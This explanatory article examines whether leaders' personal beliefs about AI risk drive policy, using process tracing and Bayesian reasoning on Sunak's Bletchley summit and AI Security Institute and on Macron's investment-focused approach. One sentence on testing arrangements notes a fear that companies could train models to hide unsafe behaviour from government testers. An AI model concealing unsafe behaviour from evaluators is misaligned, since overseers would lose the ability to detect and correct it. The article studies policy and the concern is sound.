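# Heads of government's personal convictions about AI risk as a driver of policy

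## What it means for a leader's conviction to drive AI policy

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Britain and the United States took opposing positions on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of lawmakers that AI was in danger of speeding beyond human control, according to the Associated Press (2026). The US president, Donald Trump, had called such fears a "HOAX" on social media in September, ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

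The British and American governments' policies differed in the same way as their leaders' beliefs about AI risk. Burnham wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign an agreement on AI in 2027, while Trump saw no need for international limits. Britain's public institute for AI security had about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, according to the Associated Press. Each man's belief may have produced his country's policy, but the two countries also have different stakes in the AI industry and different officials advising their leaders, and either difference could have produced the same pattern.

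A conviction here is a belief about AI that a leader holds and would act on even without political gain. It drives policy if the government would have acted differently under a leader who lacked it.

The leader whose convictions matter is the person with the final say over a government's policy, whether head of government, head of state or party chief. Formal titles don't reliably identify this person. A prime minister heads the government in France, and a premier does in China. Yet the people whose beliefs could plausibly settle those countries' AI diplomacy are Emmanuel Macron, France's president and head of state, and Xi Jinping, China's head of state and chief of the Communist Party.

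### The risks, the 2023 statement and the summits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as companies release new ones. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are not the same. People could lose control of an AI system inside one computer network and suffer only local damage, and someone could cause a catastrophe by using a fully obedient AI to design a pathogen. Many recent warnings also concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, because it could leave people less time to notice and correct a fault.

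On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The list in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's most cited scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

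The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. It said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to make it widely known that a growing number of experts shared that concern. The sentence doesn't estimate the probability of extinction or propose a law, so a politician could quote it with little political risk.

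In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in full. Six weeks later Rishi Sunak (2023), then the British prime minister, did the same in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. Both leaders also proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Exposure to similar advice would explain the shared quotation and proposal at least as well as each leader separately becoming convinced of the risk.

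Sunak's speech came a week before the first of four international meetings of governments and AI companies, which together form the AI summit series:

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris, France
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India

The British hosts at Bletchley confined the agenda to the safety of frontier models. Delegates discussed misuse by criminals and terrorists, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. They regarded the systems of the time as fairly easy to control. Civil society groups objected that the focus on future catastrophe drew attention away from present harms such as bias. The US vice president, Kamala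 Harris, made that criticism more diplomatically, asking whether a faulty algorithm that strips an old man of his health cover is not "existential for him". Leaders who use the word "existential" may therefore have quite different dangers in mind, so anyone asking whether a leader's belief moved a government needs to state that belief precisely first.

### Three claims that people run together

Let X stand for such a belief, for instance that frontier AI could escape human control within a decade. Commentary on leaders and AI often slides between three claims:

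- the leader believes X;
- the government does what X recommends;
- the government does it because the leader believes X.

To say that a leader's conviction drove AI policy is to claim that the leader held a belief about AI risk, that the government acted in a certain way, and that the belief caused the action. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Belief is private, and the usual evidence for it is a speech that staff may have written. Government conduct is mostly public, in budgets, laws, summits and appointments. The causal claim depends on what the same government would have done under a leader who did not hold the belief.

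Sunak's speech shows why it is hard to tell whether a leader's conviction drove a policy. He announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Someone worried about losing control of AI would recommend both the institute and the summit, but Sunak also argued that making Britain a leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The policy is therefore consistent with both personal conviction and economic strategy. Even proof that he was sincere would not show that his conviction drove the policy, since any other leader in his office might have done the same.

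Policy can also produce a leader's belief. A prime minister whose government already has an AI safety institute receives the institute's briefings and may come to share its outlook. A leader can hold a strong belief and still fail to act on it, because a parliament refuses or a rival power will not negotiate.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

There are four competing explanations for most of what governments have done about AI since 2023. In the *conviction* account, the leader's own belief drives policy. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary, and resists regulation even when it hurts them politically, is also acting from conviction. In the *interest* account, leaders do what benefits their country or their own political prospects, and choose arguments about risk or opportunity to suit. In the *advisers and officials* account, the belief that drives policy belongs to the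 people who brief the leader and draft the policy. In the *events* account, leaders respond to shocks such as a serious cyberattack or a sudden jump in what AI models can do, and most leaders would respond the same way.

The four lead to different expectations about when policy changes, what the leader will pay for it, and what happens after the leader goes.

| Explanation | Timing | Cost to the leader | Under a successor |
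|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Policy follows the leader's arrival or change of mind, perhaps before voters or allies ask for it | The leader persists when the policy costs votes, money or allies | Policy weakens or reverses if the successor lacks the belief |
| Interest | Policy follows changes in what the country or party stands to gain | The leader stops where costs exceed gains | Policy lasts as long as the gains do |
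| Advisers and officials | Briefings and staff appointments precede the leader's first statements | The leader accepts small costs and drops the policy when they grow | Policy continues if the officials stay, and can change under the same leader if they go |
| Events | Policy follows a shock within weeks or months, often in several countries | The shock makes inaction the costlier choice | Any successor acts in much the same way until the shock fades |

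A change of leader is only roughly an experiment, because a new leader usually brings new advisers and often a new party with different supporters. A policy reversal after an election therefore fits three of the four accounts. Continuity is more informative, because if a policy survives under a successor who plainly lacks the original leader's belief, that belief was probably not what sustained the policy, although it may still have started it.

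Evidence about officials needs the same care. The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’* reported 2023 comments by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the British Foreign Office had concluded that loss of control was plausible and would matter enormously. He said the government had then chosen a light touch towards the AI industry. Russell advocated stricter rules and was describing other people's conclusions. If he was right, some officials took the risk seriously months before Sunak's speech, as the adviser account requires, but their view was not enough at that point to change the policy.

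More than one of the explanations can be true, since an event may change a leader's mind and the new belief may then drive the policy. A 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) recommends work by Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations can also coincide, agree or include each other. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) suggests a way to keep mixed cases testable. Its example concerns presidents who abandoned a promise to protect domestic industry, either to serve voters' real interests or to enrich themselves. The paper divides the possibilities into five, from almost wholly one motive, through an even mixture, to almost wholly the other. The same scale works for a prime minister who fears AI and also wants investment. Researchers can then ask how much of the policy would have gone ahead on the economic motive alone.

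### Testing the explanations

Political scientists use process tracing to assess causal claims about single cases. They work out what evidence each explanation would leave if it were true, then search the record for it. Collier describes several tests, two of which are especially useful for studying leaders.

A hoop test sets a condition that an explanation must meet to remain viable, though meeting it proves little. For a leader's belief to explain a decision, the belief must predate it. Burnham took office in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and AISI dates from 2023. His convictions therefore cannot explain why Britain has such an institute, though they may explain his plans for the G20.

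In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports an explanation, but not finding it barely weakens the explanation. Minutes showing that a leader overruled ministers and officials to fund a safety programme, and gave fear of losing control of AI as the reason, would be smoking-gun evidence that conviction drove the policy. Governments tend to keep such records closed for years, so minutes like these are unlikely to be found soon, and their absence is weak evidence against conviction.

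Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, warns against reading "rules out" and "proves" too literally, because records contain errors and some evidence always stays hidden. He puts the tests on a scale of probability instead, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two competing explanations it is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

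The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seems than the other before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a leader is as likely to be acting from conviction as from interest, so the odds are 1 to 1. The leader gives a speech warning about the dangers of AI. A leader with a real conviction would give it with probability 0.9, and one merely following interest would give it with probability 0.8, because such speeches are easy to give and well received. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so the probability of conviction rises from 50 to 53 per cent. Suppose instead that the leader acts against his or her own interest, for example by blocking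 a popular investment on safety grounds. A convinced leader might do this with probability 0.5 and an unconvinced one with probability 0.1. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 1 and the probability of conviction rises from 50 to 83 per cent.

Fourteen of those speeches would move the odds as far as one such act, but only if each speech were independent evidence. Speeches by one leader seldom are, because the same staff write them and later ones repeat earlier ones. Bennett points out that evidence wholly determined by earlier evidence adds nothing. If the leader had a clear chance to make the costly choice and declined it, that is evidence too. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.9, and the probability of conviction falls from 50 to 36 per cent.

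Evidence can fit an explanation and still make it less probable, if it fits a rival explanation better. For example, a leader convinced of AI risk might still fill a safety speech with promises about jobs. But if a convinced leader would include those promises with probability 0.3 and a leader following interest would include them with probability 0.6, hearing them halves the odds of conviction relative to interest.

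The strength of the evidence for conviction also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove at a murder scene, which is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They therefore advise against testing an explanation against its bare negation. The blocked investment is strong evidence against the interest explanation but much weaker evidence against the adviser explanation, since determined officials might have talked an indifferent leader into the same decision. If the decision had a probability of 0.4 under the adviser explanation, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25. Separating conviction from advice requires different evidence, such as a leader keeping the policy after the advisers had left.

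Such numbers are partly arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman concede, and can't be found in any archive, but they help locate a disagreement. Fairfield and Charman suggest that a researcher can report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own starting odds. With a ratio of 5, a sceptic who began at 4 to 1 against conviction would end at 5 to 4 in favour, and a believer who began at 4 to 1 in favour would end at 20 to 1. If the sceptic still doesn't update those odds, the dispute is about the ratio, and specifically about how often a leader without the conviction would have done the same thing.

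## Sunak and the view that conviction starts initiatives

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, offers the strongest case that one leader's belief about AI started an international initiative. The belief was that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm and that governments should be able to test for the danger themselves. In March 2023 his government published a policy paper on AI that barely mentioned extreme risks, but by November he had assembled ministers from around the world and the heads of the leading AI companies at Bletchley Park to discuss them.

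### From white paper to summit

Official documents and press reports, chiefly ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), establish the main dates in 2023:

- March: the government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that favoured light regulation and described existential risk as high in impact but low in probability.
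- April: it set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to work on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.
- 24 May: Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk.
- Early June: Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington.
- 12 June: he told a technology conference in London that the three companies had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models.
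- September: the government narrowed the summit's agenda to frontier AI and renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October: Sunak gave his main speech on AI risk and announced AISI.
- 1 November: the governments at Bletchley Park published the Bletchley Declaration.

Between March and June, Sunak added international diplomacy and government testing of AI companies' models to his earlier policy, and reversed very little of it. The UK government's readout of the Downing Street meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists disinformation first among the risks and existential threats last. Sunak defended the white paper at that meeting and still opposed new legislation in November.

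Official language about extreme risk grew stronger as the summit approached. Fortune (2023) reported on a draft communiqué, dated 16 October, that referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the most dangerous capabilities of AI models. The word "catastrophic" stayed in the final Declaration. On 25 October the government published a discussion paper concluding that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. Experts in the Government Office for Science nevertheless considered such a threat "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*.

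Every government at the summit, including those of the United States and China, signed the Declaration, a joint statement about the nature of AI risks that created no legal duties. On the second day, a smaller group of like-minded governments agreed with AI companies to test new models before release. The participants also commissioned a scientific report on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host later summits. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said he had called the meeting because leaders had a responsibility to address the dangers of new technology, however difficult.

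Critics objected to the guest list as well as the focus on future catastrophe. More than 100 people signed an open letter saying that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to TRT World's *UK kicks off world's first AI safety summit*. Cori Crider, a lawyer who campaigns on technology, said that a prime minister who was serious about safety would have involved Britain's labour and data protection regulators. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the event a "missed opportunity". Sunak had also hoped for more than he got. The UK government reportedly gave up on ideas such as a new regulatory body when other governments showed little enthusiasm, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other G7 leader to attend. *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) found few details about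 the promised access to models.

### The meeting with the laboratory chiefs

Sunak traces the summit to the meeting on 24 May. He gave his account in the spring of 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had come to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that it would create new risks he would have to deal with while in office. Sunak thought about this overnight, and the next day he told his staff that they needed to do something about it and that world leaders should have a dedicated forum on AI.

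Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave TIME a different version. They said it began with a polite discussion of economic opportunities, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit that, according to TIME, Britain was already planning for November.

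The two accounts support different explanations. If Sunak's is right, the executives gave him the concern and he decided what to do about it, so both outside advice and his own conviction played a part. If TIME's anonymous sources are right, he was already concerned when the executives arrived, which supports independent conviction better than his own account does.

Both versions have problems. The declaration that put AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew about it in advance or TIME's sources merged two conversations. Sunak was recalling events three years later, and he dated his push for a summit to "early '23", which only loosely fits late May. The official readout doesn't mention a summit, which slightly favours his version, though a government might well keep such a plan quiet until it had American support.

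The conviction explanation passes the hoop test only if Sunak's concern came before his decision to hold the summit. He had discussed existential threats by 24 May and announced the summit about two weeks later, so by his own account the explanation passes. But if planning began before the 24 May meeting, its readout can't show that his concern came first.

### Outside warnings and advisers

Sunak had heard warnings from several sources by the end of May. In March more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, told ITPro Today that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after that letter. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times warning against a race to "God-like AI", and by June he was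 chairing the government's taskforce.

These shocks cannot fully explain the summit, because leaders in Washington, Brussels and Paris heard the same warnings and did not call one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Britain had not won a contest to host the meeting and that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all. Something about Britain or its prime minister made the difference. It was not necessarily Sunak, because Britain had particular advantages, including the London headquarters of Google DeepMind.

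The influence of advisers is a more serious rival explanation. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies, helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to TIME. The government had created it before Sunak met the three executives, so the meeting cannot explain why it was created. Clifford later took charge of organising the summit. At a London conference in June he urged people who cared about AI safety to look for jobs or secondments in government, where he saw a huge gap in knowledge of the subject.

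The order of events partly matches the adviser explanation. Clifford's work on the taskforce came before Sunak's first warnings, but Hogarth's appointment came after the Downing Street meeting, and a prime minister who was already worried might well have chosen him for that reason. The influence of advisers and lobbyists also had limits. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, presented officials and Sunak's special advisers on AI with a paper that explored licensing the most powerful models, but Sunak did not adopt licensing.

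Sunak openly acknowledges how much he relied on staff to deliver the summit. He told Tools and Weapons that a prime minister can announce things and make a few important phone calls, but that his team had to visit the capitals and companies. The idea, by his account, was his own. Officials' recollections of who first proposed a summit, and when, would test that account better than his own statements.

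### How the taskforce became AISI

AISI came about more gradually than the summit, and officials played a larger part in founding it. They modelled the taskforce on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and in May its remit still covered both AI safety and better public services. Safety became more prominent once Hogarth took over.

Sunak's clearest personal contribution was securing access to the models. At the meeting on 24 May he persuaded each of the three companies to let the taskforce examine its latest models before release, according to TIME. When he announced the deal in June, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what it meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model and are among a company's most valuable secrets, and the companies refused. Officials soon found that the planned tests would work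 through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

The two sides then settled on a compromise. The companies would keep no logs of the government's tests, because some researchers feared that a company that could see the tests could train its models to hide unsafe behaviour. The testers would keep classified information out of their questions and use harmless substitutes. For example, they could ask a model for detailed help with a safe virus and infer how well it would help with a dangerous one.

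Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body in November. Its American counterpart appeared the same week but was probably not an imitation, since BNN Bloomberg (2023) quoted a British official as saying that Washington had told London of its plans months earlier. That another government was preparing a safety institute at roughly the same time, without Sunak, makes it more likely that Britain would have founded something similar under a different prime minister, though perhaps with less money and less access. The next government kept the institute, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham cited its judgement to lawmakers that year.

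### A legacy, a next job, good news and Brexit

Sunak's critics offered less flattering motives. Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, that the scale of the effort suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps another on his future. The timing is consistent with this, since Sunak was deeply unpopular and had to face an election by January 2025. But a wish for a legacy would explain only why he wanted a memorable event, and does little to explain why he chose AI safety. It is also hard to separate from conviction, since leaders tend to want a legacy in a field they think is important.

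Some commentators suspected that Sunak wanted a job in Silicon Valley, especially after he ended the summit by interviewing Musk in front of an audience. He later took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs, examined the Anthropic role in its *Advice Letter* (2025) and found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic, and his only recorded meeting with the company was the joint one in May 2023. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic had contacted him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would donate his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

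ACOBA also described Sunak as "the driving force" behind the summit. This is useful as an official description, but the committee was assessing a job application, using information from Sunak, the company and the Cabinet Office. It had no reason to investigate who first thought of the summit.

Sunak's advisory jobs are weak evidence of his motives in 2023. AI companies had reason to hire the host of the first summit whatever his motives had been, and a politician with a genuine interest in AI would be glad to accept. The jobs matter more for judging what he says now. Sunak told the Bletchley story to an executive of one company he advises, and in his account the head of another played a leading part. He said himself that he would be expected to defend Anthropic. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, sought ACOBA's advice in 2025 about a paid post at Anthropic, so at least one potential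 witness from his staff has a similar interest.

A third reading is that a struggling government wanted good news. ITPro Today reported that people in Britain saw the push on AI as image-building for Sunak. Yet a summit on AI safety was an inefficient way to win votes. Gill thought voters were unlikely to notice if it succeeded. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* reported that Labour used the Musk interview to call Sunak "out of touch" during a cost-of-living crisis. The summit could also have failed in public. A week beforehand, Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* described turbulent preparations, and several important guests confirmed very late.

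Those drawbacks are only moderate evidence against the electoral motive. Downing Street may have expected better coverage than it got. The government also gave up little, since £100 million is a small part of its budget and no large group of voters or donors lost anything. Sunak risked his reputation and his time, which is weaker evidence of conviction than sacrificing money or support would be.

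The post-Brexit explanation is harder to dismiss. Britain had struggled for relevance since leaving the European Union in 2020, and Sunak was trying to establish it as the world's third AI power. But this motive alone cannot explain why the subject changed within ten weeks. It was already present in the white paper of March 2023, which aimed to offer companies lighter rules than Brussels did.

Britain's interest in leading on AI, combined with events, could also explain Sunak's initiative. The success of ChatGPT had made leadership on AI more valuable, and no other government had claimed the subject of extreme risk. On the eve of the summit, Joe White, then Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. That describes a search for a diplomatic niche, but White also said that the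 world faced a new class of challenge and had to stop AI systems from getting "out of control". A prime minister convinced of the danger could have used the niche argument to persuade other governments, so the two motives are compatible. Still, White's explanation is what we would expect if interest drove the initiative, and a government acting on fear alone would have had less need to give it.

### Whether Sunak's caution counts against conviction

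Sunak's own words are the best evidence against a strong conviction about AI risk. In the October speech he placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", as Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He declined on principle to rush into regulation, because he believed in innovation, and asked how lawmakers could write sensible rules for something they did not yet fully understand. The government's discussion paper identified the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of AI, which someone who feared extinction would be unlikely to rank first.

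Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". The government also held back in the dispute over model weights. It could have threatened legislation when the companies refused, but officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with them.

Sunak's later statements also suggest a moderate belief in AI risk. In 2026 he told Tools and Weapons that a serious AI accident would provoke a backlash and then cumbersome regulation, so safety work protects innovation. He spoke longest about the danger of cyberattacks by criminals and hostile states, and barely mentioned the loss of human control. At the New Delhi summit that February, he said the first summit had begun with safety to address emerging risks, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026).

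Sunak's defenders can reply that an institute and a summit are what a worried but uncertain leader would choose. A simple calculation with invented figures shows when this is right. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that frontier AI will cause a disaster costing 100 units. A strict law would prevent the disaster but cost 10 units in lost growth, whether or not the danger is real. An institute costs 0.1 units, and the government will pass the law only if the institute finds the danger. The institute never raises a false alarm. The expected costs are:

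| Choice | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 |
| Pass the law now | 10 | 10 |
| Institute that always finds a real danger in time | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Institute that finds it half the time | 2.85 | 11.1 |

At 5 per cent, the law's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and the institute is the best choice even if it misses half of the real dangers. A leader can therefore take the risk seriously and refuse to legislate without being inconsistent. At 20 per cent, a reliable institute is still the best choice, but an unreliable one is slightly worse than passing the law at once.

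The answer therefore depends on how likely Sunak thought a catastrophe was and how much he trusted the tests. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks. If Sunak understood that in 2023, his refusal to legislate suggests he thought a catastrophe was fairly unlikely, which matches his public statements. Tudorache's objection is a much stronger argument against the idea that Sunak was very afraid of a catastrophe than against the claim that he thought one was unlikely but worth preparing for.

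However, a leader who cared only about investment could have made the same choices, because the companies preferred voluntary testing to a law. A promise to legislate if the tests found a serious danger would have distinguished a leader who was waiting for evidence from one who was not. In 2026, after Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software, Sunak said that ad hoc arrangements were probably no longer enough. He wanted developers above a certain threshold to submit their models to an independent expert body. A leader who had been waiting for evidence would behave this way, but Sunak was out of office by then and risked nothing by making the recommendation.

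### Which parts of the summit depended on Sunak

Britain's role as host is easy to connect to Sunak personally. No other country was competing for it, and he himself sought the support of President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen. He recalls that Biden called Britain a great place for the first summit and promised to send his vice president. It is less clear that he wanted to host because he feared AI, since another prime minister might have wanted to host for the prestige.

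Sunak also appears to have set the fast pace. The summit took place about five months after it was announced, and Sunak says some people in government doubted they could organise it in time. He is the only person to have described these doubts, though Gill independently noted how quickly the government had arranged the event. Electoral pressure does not explain the hurry particularly well, because the election could have been held as late as 14 months after the summit.

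The focus on frontier AI is not good evidence of Sunak's conviction because it could have come from too many sources. White attributed the choice to the prime minister but gave a diplomatic reason for it. Clifford and Hogarth shared the concern with extreme risks, and the companies approved of the emphasis. Sunak now also gives a tactical reason, which is that an agenda confined to national security can keep support across political parties, while social questions tend to divide them.

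The invitation to China is the feature most closely tied to Sunak. Martin called it "a very big call" by the prime minister, and Sunak describes weighing it personally and discussing it with Biden, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. He said that leaving China out would have been easier and that few people would have objected. He gave a reason that concerns AI risk: the technology was developing there too and crossed borders. He also limited the political damage by holding separate sessions for allies. A desire for a legacy could have led him to the same decision, since a declaration signed by both the United States and China would have been a greater achievement. But his immediate predecessor, Liz Truss, opposed the invitation, in a row that the writer Calum Chace described at the time. Opposing it was easier from outside office, but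 her opposition is some evidence that a different Conservative prime minister would have left China out.

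## Macron and the view that national interest comes first

Emmanuel Macron became president of France in 2017 and has held office through all four AI summits, long enough to see whether his view of AI changed when France's position did. He believes that AI is mainly an economic and strategic opportunity, which Europe is in danger of missing, and that its most extreme risks are too speculative to guide policy. Until early 2026 that belief matched France's interests so closely that national interest is nearly sufficient as an explanation.

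### France's stake in AI

Three French researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023, and within months investors valued it at about $2 billion. The company gave France one of the few developers outside the United States and China that could build competitive language models. Mistral published the weights of its early models, so anyone could download and modify them. This open-weight approach attracted users quickly, but a developer can't recall released weights if someone later finds a danger.

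France also had electricity to sell. Nuclear reactors generate about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 it exported a record surplus. Data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours, and their owners prefer low-carbon power, so France could make investors an offer that few European countries could beat.

France depended on American firms for cloud computing, advanced chips and most of its AI models. A French president therefore had reason to protect a domestic alternative and to resist rules that would be harder on a young company than on Google or Microsoft.

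### France and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, mostly regulates uses of AI. A system that screens job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than a spam filter. General-purpose models don't have a single use, so lawmakers had to decide whether the companies that build them should have duties of their own.

France's position on regulating general-purpose AI changed. In the first half of 2022, it chaired the negotiations among EU governments and circulated a draft that would have put some duties on providers of these models. In November 2023, near the end of the talks, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Macron was president both times, but the French AI company Mistral was founded in between. By November 2023, Macron's former digital minister, Cédric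 O, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and was campaigning against the stricter rules.

The comparison isn't perfect. A country that chairs EU negotiations is supposed to broker a compromise, so the 2022 draft may not have reflected what France wanted. ChatGPT also appeared between the two dates and raised the economic stakes for everyone. Still, Germany's Olaf Scholz and Italy's Giorgia Meloni came from quite different political traditions and reached the same position, which suggests that it didn't require Macron's particular beliefs. Germany had its own AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha. Italy had no company of similar standing, so national interest explains its support less well.

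The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with lighter duties for many open-weight models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A few days later Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and pointed out that Britain would have no such rules. His objection was about competition, and he could have made it whether or not he thought the models were safe. France nevertheless voted for the final text in February 2024. This fits the interest explanation, which predicts that a government will give way once further resistance would do its interests more harm than good.

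### From the 2018 strategy to the 2024 commission

Macron presented his first AI strategy in March 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money over his first term. It followed a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. In an interview with Wired that month, Macron said he wanted France to take part in the coming disruption, because otherwise it would suffer the effects without gaining the jobs. He also worried about privacy and democracy, and opposed weapons that could kill without a human decision. His concern was how people and companies would use AI, and he said little about losing control of it.

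In September 2023 Macron's prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a commission on AI to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. The same month, Sunak's government narrowed its summit to frontier AI. Both governments had faced the same events, so events alone can't explain why their plans differed so much.

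The French Artificial Intelligence Commission delivered its report, *AI*, to Macron in March 2024. The report made 25 proposals, mostly about investment, skills, computing power and data, and treated existential risk as hypothetical. The economist Philippe Aghion chaired the commission with Anne Bouverot, who had run a telecoms industry body. Its members included Cédric O; Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral; and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival.

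A government that wanted a neutral assessment of extreme risk would probably have picked different members. Their task was to find ways for France to compete, so the choice fits the explanation that national interest drove Macron's position. It is also consistent with the explanation that advisers shaped his views, because he may have taken his low estimate of the risk from people like these. In either case, the report is poor evidence that he held an independent conviction.

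### What changed at the Paris summit

Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French named it the AI Action Summit, replacing the "Safety" in the Bletchley summit's title, and organised the work into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject of the first summit, became part of the trust track. Bouverot, by then Macron's special envoy for the summit, dismissed some fears of catastrophic AI as science fiction. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems "that preserve our sovereignty".

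Macron used the summit to attract investment. He urged AI companies to choose France over Britain, the United States or China (Landi, 2025, *‘Long live AI’*). He also promised to build AI infrastructure as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). In his speech closing the first day (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*), he greeted the entrepreneurs and investors in the hall and switched to English after a few words of French. He told companies to "plug, baby, plug", contrasting France's ready supply of electricity with Donald Trump's call to drill for oil.

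Macron announced €109 billion of investment in computing clusters and data centres, according to Modern Ghana's *AI showcase pays off for France*. Most of it was private money, and the largest pledges came from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

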